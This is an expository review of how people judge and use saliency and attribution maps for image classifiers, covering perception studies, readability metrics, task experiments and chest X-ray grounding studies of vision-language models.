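If people judge maps by how well they fit the object, the way software draws a map might change their verdict. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested this with Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs in which the object's outline was known. They drew the maps in three ways:

- A binary mask shows every pixel whose score is above a threshold.
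- A contour display draws five lines, each through points with equal scores.
- A heatmap gives every score its own colour.

The 90 participants were 41 college students and 49 people recruited online, most of whom probably knew little about AI. Each saw only one type of display, with 30 people per type. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw one map drawn with nine different settings, such as nine thresholds for the mask, and selected all the pictures they thought faithfully captured the object. Participants were instructed to consider whether the highlighted area mostly covered the object, mostly stayed within it, and included its most characteristic parts. The number of pictures selected, from zero to nine, measured how readily people accepted the map.

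Zhao and colleagues chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly, because they expected the display to matter most in unclear cases. A third of the maps covered most of the object but extended far beyond it, a third lay mostly inside the object but missed most of it, and the rest partially overlapped it.

The type of display had no significant effect on its own, but it changed how strongly acceptance depended on the overlap between the map and the object, measured as their shared area divided by their combined area. When this overlap rose by 0.1, people accepted about 0.85 more pictures with contours, 0.80 more with heatmaps, and 0.44 more with masks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that contours and heatmaps let viewers discount weakly highlighted regions, whereas a mask shows all highlighted regions as equally important. Contours and heatmaps didn't differ significantly, though participants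 reported slightly more mental effort with contours.

The direction of the misfit had a larger effect. People accepted 3.59 of the nine pictures on average if the map was too large, compared with 2.41 if it was too small. The overlap measure can't capture this preference. If a map covers a share $a$ of the object and a share $b$ of the map lies on the object, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{1/a + 1/b - 1}$$

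Swapping $a$ and $b$ does not change this score. A map that covers 80% of the object, with 20% of the map's area on the object, scores 0.19. So does a map that covers 20% of the object, with 80% of the map's area on the object.

This preference could favour blurred maps, since blurring spreads high scores beyond the object's edge. It could also count against an accurate map. If a classifier recognises a dog by its ears alone, an accurate map highlights only the ears, which is too small an area by these participants' standard.

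Preferences also depended on the settings within each type of display. For maps that were too large, people preferred higher thresholds or a higher lowest contour, which shrink the visible area. The cut-off can therefore change how well aligned the same scores look.

Zhao and colleagues found that the way a map is displayed affects how people judge its fit. They used only Grad-CAM maps, which are coarse and smooth, and acknowledge that maps with finer detail remain to be tested. Their results therefore don't show how people would judge a scattered map.

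### Total variation as a measure of readability

Experiments with people take time and money, so some researchers use a formula to estimate how readable a map is. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) used one such formula, total variation, to test whether calibrating a classifier also makes its attribution maps more "human-friendly". Calibration adjusts a trained classifier's probabilities so that, for example, predictions made with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time.

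For each map, they used a standard method to choose a threshold, set the pixels above it to one and the rest to zero, and computed the total variation of the result. The total variation of a two-level image is the number of pairs of neighbouring pixels in which only one is highlighted, so it measures the combined length of the borders around the highlighted regions.

Calibration lowered this value or left it unchanged. The reduction was largest, about tenfold, for the learned masks of Fong and Vedaldi. Part of that reduction may come from the method's penalty on total variation, because calibration changes the class probability and therefore the penalty's relative weight.

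Scafarto and colleagues conclude that the maps became easier for people to read, but they did not test this with readers. They justify the measure by saying that people recognise the structures that smoothly varying maps tend to highlight. They cite the SmoothGrad paper for the idea that maps should vary smoothly, and in that paper Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye.

A map with shorter borders is not necessarily easier to read. A one-pixel-wide line drawing of a bird has nearly twice the total variation of a filled silhouette, because the line has a border on each side, yet most people would recognise the bird in both. A blob in an empty corner has the same total variation as an identical blob on the bird, and a blank map has none. The threshold also removes faint speckle that a viewer would see in the original map.

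Tests of total variation against people's judgements are hard to find, and the nearest evidence concerns other measures of complexity. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used JPEG compression to estimate the complexity of maps from six attribution methods. This measure is related to total variation because smooth pictures usually compress well. The paper compared these estimates with how much the maps helped people predict a classifier's answers. In one dataset, where the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, the method with the simplest maps helped most. In a second dataset the relation was inconclusive, and in a third no method helped. With only six methods per dataset, even a strong correlation could easily be due to some other difference between the methods.

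Zhao and colleagues measured the entropy of maps, which is low if most pixels share a few score levels and high if the scores are spread over many. People were less likely to accept high-entropy maps drawn as masks or contours. But entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are, so shuffling the pixels of a smooth map would produce a scattered map with the same entropy.

Several other common measures share this weakness. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) lists three measures of complexity: the Gini index, entropy, and the number of scores above a threshold. None of them changes if the pixels are shuffled. *Explaining What Machines See* instead divides the highest score by the average, so a map rates best when one pixel is bright and the rest are black. The paper claims that a high ratio makes a map easier to understand.

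*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) compared people's scores for explanations with two automatic measures, sparseness and max-sensitivity, and found no significant correlation overall. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) tested seven automatic measures for counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the model to decide differently. The measures' correlations with human ratings varied greatly between datasets, so a measure that predicts people's opinions in one setting may fail in another.

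### What a rating can and cannot show

Suppose an object covers the first two of four pixels, and a viewer sees the map (1, 1, 0, 0). This map is correct if the classifier is $x_1 + x_2$, but wrong if it is $x_1 + x_3$. The viewer sees the same map in both cases and has no reason to rate it differently. The correct map for $x_1 + x_3$ is (1, 0, 1, 0), which would probably get a lower rating because half of its attribution lies outside the object.

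A viewer can compare a map with the image and with their own idea of what matters, but not with the classifier's computation, so their ratings can reflect their expectations. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) reports a study in which 32 people selected the parts of an image they considered important and rated how truthful several heatmaps were. They gave higher ratings to heatmaps that agreed better with their own selections.

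Asking more specific questions doesn't necessarily help. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, the 65 students ranked the three networks in the same order for sufficiency and trust. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) similarly found that ratings of qualities such as completeness, trust and consistency mostly rose and fell together across 30 scenarios. People may be answering each question with the same overall impression. If so, a question about faithfulness would mostly measure that impression again.

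Ratings can also depend on the viewers' expertise. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), beginners gave the most favourable ratings and experts the least, on questions that included whether an explanation accurately reflected the model. Those explanations were not attribution maps, but a similar effect could make the small preference studies hard to generalise, since they used only beginners.

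Ratings are still useful for measuring whether people find a map clear and would want to use it. A map that accurately describes a classifier helps little if nobody can understand it. Colin and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much information an explanation contains and how easy it is to understand, with the most useful explanations somewhere in between. But they warn that liking an explanation doesn't make someone better at predicting what the model will do.

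People's confidence in their reading of a map is as unreliable a guide as their liking for it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports that people who used Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps to judge what a network relied on were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

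## What people can do with the maps: task experiments and medical images

Task experiments measure what viewers learn from a map about the classifier, by asking people questions with known answers and counting how often they are right. Researchers have used four main designs:

- People study images together with their maps and the classifier's answers, then predict its answers for new images.
- People see an image and the classifier's answer, and judge whether the answer is right.
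- Researchers plant a shortcut in the training images, such as a caption that names the class, and ask people whether the classifier relies on it.
- People classify images with the classifier's help, and researchers compare their accuracy with that of people or classifiers working alone.

A good experiment also has one group that sees no maps and another that sees maps made without the classifier. Otherwise, the classifier's maps might seem to help people when the task is easy or when any highlighting of the object would help.

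### A caption as a planted shortcut

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* used photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption written in each image. The researchers trained four networks on versions of this dataset, including one where the caption always named the class and one where it was always random. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, and concluded that a network relied on the picture if its accuracy stayed high and on the caption if its accuracy fell. For cabs, every network relied more on the picture than on the caption.

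Fifty people then saw maps from one of the two extreme networks. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and the two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they looked at four images with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 300 judgements, chance alone would typically shift the result by about three percentage points.

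SmoothGrad had no general advantage over Integrated Gradients. Whenever one of them led people to the right answer, the other did not. People who saw the cab maps thought the caption mattered more for the network trained with correct captions, but they saw no clear difference for the network trained with random captions.

People may have confused a region's brightness with its share of the total score. Suppose a caption fills 10% of an image with an average score of 0.6, and the picture fills the other 90% with an average score of 0.2. The caption looks three times as bright, but the picture holds three times as much of the total (0.18 compared with 0.06). Blurring the map would hardly change either region's total, so it would not make this comparison easier.

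The "correct" answers are also only approximate. A network might use the stronger of two signals, one from the picture and one from the caption, much as $f_2$ takes the larger of two pair averages. Removing the caption would then leave the network's accuracy high, so the test would count the picture as more important. But if the caption's signal were slightly stronger in a given image, a gradient map would correctly put the entire score on the caption. This could explain some of the wrong answers for the network trained with correct captions. It is less likely to explain those for the other network, because using random words would not have improved its accuracy.

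People did better in some other experiments with planted faults. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of attribution maps and finds the most consistent benefits in tasks of this kind. In one study by Achtibat and colleagues, Grad-CAM helped people notice that a classifier relied on an artefact in the data, while people who used Integrated Gradients did no better than chance. In two studies by Adebayo and colleagues, participants decided whether to recommend a classifier for sale. Maps made them less likely to recommend a biased one, but did not lead them to reject it completely.

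### Predicting the classifier's answers

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people for the most direct comparison of noisy and smooth maps. Participants studied images with the classifier's answers, and most groups also saw maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new images without maps. Hiding the maps at this stage is important because a map can give the answer away. The usefulness of a method is the ratio

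$$\frac{\text{accuracy after training with maps}}{\text{accuracy after training without maps}}$$

combined over three sessions. A value above 1 means that the maps helped.

The first of the three pairs of classes was the huskies and wolves that the classifier told apart by the background. The second was two kinds of leaf that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third came from ImageNet, and the classifier had misclassified half of the images. Each group had 30 people per dataset. The control maps highlighted parts of the image that catch the eye and did not depend on the classifier.

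| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Raw gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The raw gradient and SmoothGrad rows use the same classifier and images, so comparing them shows the effect of averaging over noisy copies. Averaging clearly helped with huskies and wolves, and the coarse maps from Grad-CAM helped more. The background is a large region, so a map doesn't need fine detail to show that the classifier uses it.

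SmoothGrad's advantage there narrowed between the first and third sessions. In the first session, people who had studied raw gradient maps predicted 53.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 68.7% for those who had studied SmoothGrad maps. By the third session, the figures were 73.3% and 78.0%, while people who had seen no maps reached 62.9%. Viewers may therefore be able to learn from noisy maps with more practice.

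For leaves, the raw gradient did as well as SmoothGrad and slightly better than Grad-CAM. For the ImageNet classes, the raw gradient left accuracy unchanged, and people trained with the smoother maps did somewhat worse than people trained without maps. With 30 people per group, small differences between methods could easily be due to chance.

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful of the methods they tested. But Grad-CAM has a slightly higher average across the three scores, 1.11 compared with 1.09, because of its large lead on huskies and wolves. They also found that none of the faithfulness measures they examined seemed to predict whether a method would help people.

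Müller attributes the failure on ImageNet to a limit of the maps, which show where the important pixels are but not what the classifier detects there. The classifier confused two similar species of fox, so the maps probably looked almost the same whether its answer was right or wrong. Smoothing a map can't add information about what the classifier detects.

### Judging whether an answer is right

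Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special training to accept or reject the labels that a ResNet-34 gave to images. One experiment used all kinds of ImageNet photographs and the other used 120 breeds of dog. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most groups also saw one kind of visual aid:

- a Grad-CAM map
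- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a set of pixels that supports the label most strongly and smooths the result
- a map from a salient-object detector, which highlights the most noticeable object without using the ResNet-34
- the three most similar training images with the same label

The researchers also tried the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The main experiment therefore compares smooth maps with each other and with no map, and doesn't measure how much worse noisy maps would have been.

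The table gives the participants' average accuracy. A third of the selected images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial examples with wrong labels.

| Visual aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

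On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly between the three kinds of map. For dogs, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps or similar training images did significantly worse than people who saw no visual aid. If all three types of image came up equally often, someone who rejected every label would be right 66.7% of the time, which is higher than any group's accuracy for dogs. People evidently accepted too many wrong labels. Müller suggests that when people don't know the objects well, seeing a map makes them more likely to agree with the classifier.

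For ordinary photographs, Nguyen and colleagues also weighted the results by how often each type of image occurs in the full dataset. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence level was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw a map were right up to 88.8% of the time. But the maps from the salient-object detector helped about as much as the other two. Much of the benefit may therefore come from drawing attention to the object, which requires no information about the classifier.

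HIVE, a 2022 experiment by a different Kim and colleagues, compared participants' performance with guessing. As Müller describes it, participants saw an image and chose among four possible classes, each shown with its own map. The labels were generic, such as "class 1", so the maps were the only clue. People did better than chance when the classifier was right, but the maps could also lead them to accept wrong predictions. Doing better than chance shows only that the maps contained some usable information, which could be true of both smooth and noisy maps.

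### Results across many experiments

In Müller's review, 47 of the 68 studies compared showing maps with showing none. Of these 47, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 70% found no effect in at least one condition, and 30% found that maps made performance worse in at least one condition. A study can appear in more than one group.

The task mattered more than the attribution method. Maps helped people understand the classifier mostly when its answer was wrong, but helped them classify images themselves only when its answer was right. In this second kind of task, maps succeeded mainly as a teaching aid. People who saw them while learning to tell similar categories apart did better in a later test.

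The quality of the maps had surprisingly little effect. In one study, people estimated ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. But Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed, easily interpreted maps could lead people to agree with a classifier whether or not it was right. Biessmann and Refiano suggested that easier-to-use maps may also make people more likely to repeat the classifier's errors. Smoothing could therefore make a wrong answer more convincing if it makes the map easier to read.

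Famiglini and colleagues found that radiologists diagnosed bone fractures more accurately with detailed maps than with coarse ones, but only those with more expertise benefited. These experts may have been better able to work out what a small highlighted spot meant.

The evidence for these conclusions is uneven. Only about half of the studies reported a statistical analysis of how people performed. Grad-CAM appeared in 57% of the studies and SmoothGrad in 21%, so a large part of the evidence concerns maps that were already smooth. The review covers work found up to February 2024.

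### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

In medical images, experts can mark the region that should matter for a diagnosis, and researchers can compare attribution maps with those marks. Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues tested seven widely used attribution methods this way on ten conditions seen on chest X-rays, including lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts. According to Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*, the maps consistently located the abnormalities less well than radiologists. Rajpurkar concluded that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions, although some clinics already use them for quality control.

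Small abnormalities are especially hard to locate. *XBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that link chest X-rays with text, cites earlier findings that attribution maps often miss them. For coarse methods, the size of the grid squares explains part of this failure. If each score in a Grad-CAM map covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels lies inside one of these squares, highlighting exactly the right square gives an overlap of only $100/1024$, or about 0.10, even though the map is as accurate as its grid allows.

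Experts can also grade maps directly. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heatmaps from a model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. They judged 54.3% clinically acceptable, including 44.8% that were centred precisely on the abnormality. Another 26.7% got the lowest grade, mostly because the hottest area lay on pacemaker leads or other devices.

A 2026 study from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared an overlap score with radiologists' judgements. It tested four vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped best with the regions radiologists had marked, followed by MedGemma's, but two radiologists rated MedGemma higher, The New Indian Express reports.

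The researchers suggest that broader heatmaps could be more useful because radiologists also examine the area around an abnormality to judge its extent. Suppose an abnormality covers 100 pixels. A 100-pixel map that covers 70 of those pixels has an overlap of $70/130 = 0.54$. A 400-pixel map that covers all 100 has an overlap of only $100/400 = 0.25$, but it also includes the surrounding area.

This explanation is still a guess. The two models differ in many ways besides the breadth of their heatmaps, and two radiologists are a very small sample. A better test would show radiologists the same MAIRA-2 heatmaps with different amounts of blur. A preference for the blurred ones would be evidence about what helps radiologists read an X-ray, but not about what the model used.

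The study also compared the models' heatmaps with simple anatomical templates, a control that many comparisons lack. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian news report, describes these templates, which are built from averaged data and mark where an abnormality usually appears. If a condition appears in the lower left lung in 80% of patients, a map that always highlights the lower left lung will be right 80% of the time without using the X-ray. In typical cases, the models' heatmaps were no more accurate than the templates. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located the abnormality from the image itself only when it was in an unusual place.

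Consistent with this pattern, the models located abnormalities less well when the researchers removed the diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, said that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap.

### A wrong map or a wrong classifier

If a map highlights a pacemaker lead instead of a diseased lung, the classifier may have correctly used the lung, in which case the map is wrong. Or the classifier may have used the lead, perhaps because patients with pacemakers are more likely to be seriously ill. The map is then accurate, and the problem is in the classifier. The overlap with the radiologist's outline is equally low in both cases, so a developer can't tell from it whether to replace the attribution method or retrain the classifier.

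Researchers can test how much the classifier relies on the abnormality and on the highlighted lead by covering each in turn and recording how much the class score drops.

| Covering the abnormality | Covering the lead | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop | Little change | The map is wrong |
| Little change | Large drop | The classifier relies on the lead, and the map is right |
| Large drop | Large drop | The classifier uses both, and the map omits one |
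| Little change | Little change | The classifier uses something else, or has enough evidence left |

As in pixel-removal tests, the cover itself can disturb the classifier. Filling the area with realistic tissue instead reduces this problem. In the last row, the classifier may also behave like $f_2$, whose output hardly changes when only one pair is covered. Covering both areas at once would show whether it does.

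There is some reason to suspect the urgency classifier. In a separate test of 100 cases, its severity ratings agreed poorly with a radiologist's, scoring only 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model that rates severity this poorly may well rely on pacemaker leads, but the low agreement doesn't prove that it did so in any particular image. Covering the leads would test this more directly.

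Conversely, a map can overlap well with the abnormality even though the classifier used something else. In typical cases the anatomical templates, which contain no information about any model, matched the radiologists' regions as well as the models' heatmaps did. High overlap is therefore not enough to show that a map is faithful or that the classifier uses appropriate evidence.

A vision-language model may also barely use the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports an audit of nine systems in which researchers covered the relevant region, covered an irrelevant one, or swapped in another patient's scan with the same label. Three systems ignored the image, five used it only for some findings, and one behaved inconsistently.

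If a model ignores the X-ray, an accurate attribution map would be close to zero everywhere. Software that stretches each map across the full colour range would still display bright spots, and a radiologist would see them as a failure to find the disease.

This could explain the results in *Attention Without Grounding* (2026). In attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to each part of the image, only 3.7% of MedGemma's attention fell inside the boxes that marked abnormalities, compared with 5.2% for boxes placed at random far from the abnormality. On a second set of 643 cases with detailed outlines by radiologists, no attribution method for vision-language models placed more than 22% of its total score inside the outlines.

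The researchers also tested two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays, and both classifiers' maps matched the radiologists' regions significantly better than shuffled maps did. The X-rays and the overlap measures therefore can't explain the vision-language models' poor results. The remaining explanations are that the attribution methods work badly on these models or that the models make little use of the marked regions. Related work supports the second explanation for at least one model, LLaVA-RAD, whose answers with the image matched its answers from text alone 99.1% of the time.

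In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) also question whether the usual attribution methods reflect the visual evidence behind a model's answers. A radiologist's outline marks the evidence for the disease, but researchers have to change the image to find out whether the model used that evidence.

Blurring can make the two failures harder to separate. Suppose a pacemaker lead passes close to an abnormality, and a classifier uses only the lead. A sharp map would highlight a thin line that an expert would recognise as the lead. After blurring, the bright area would also cover the abnormality, and the expert might take the map as evidence that the classifier had found the disease.
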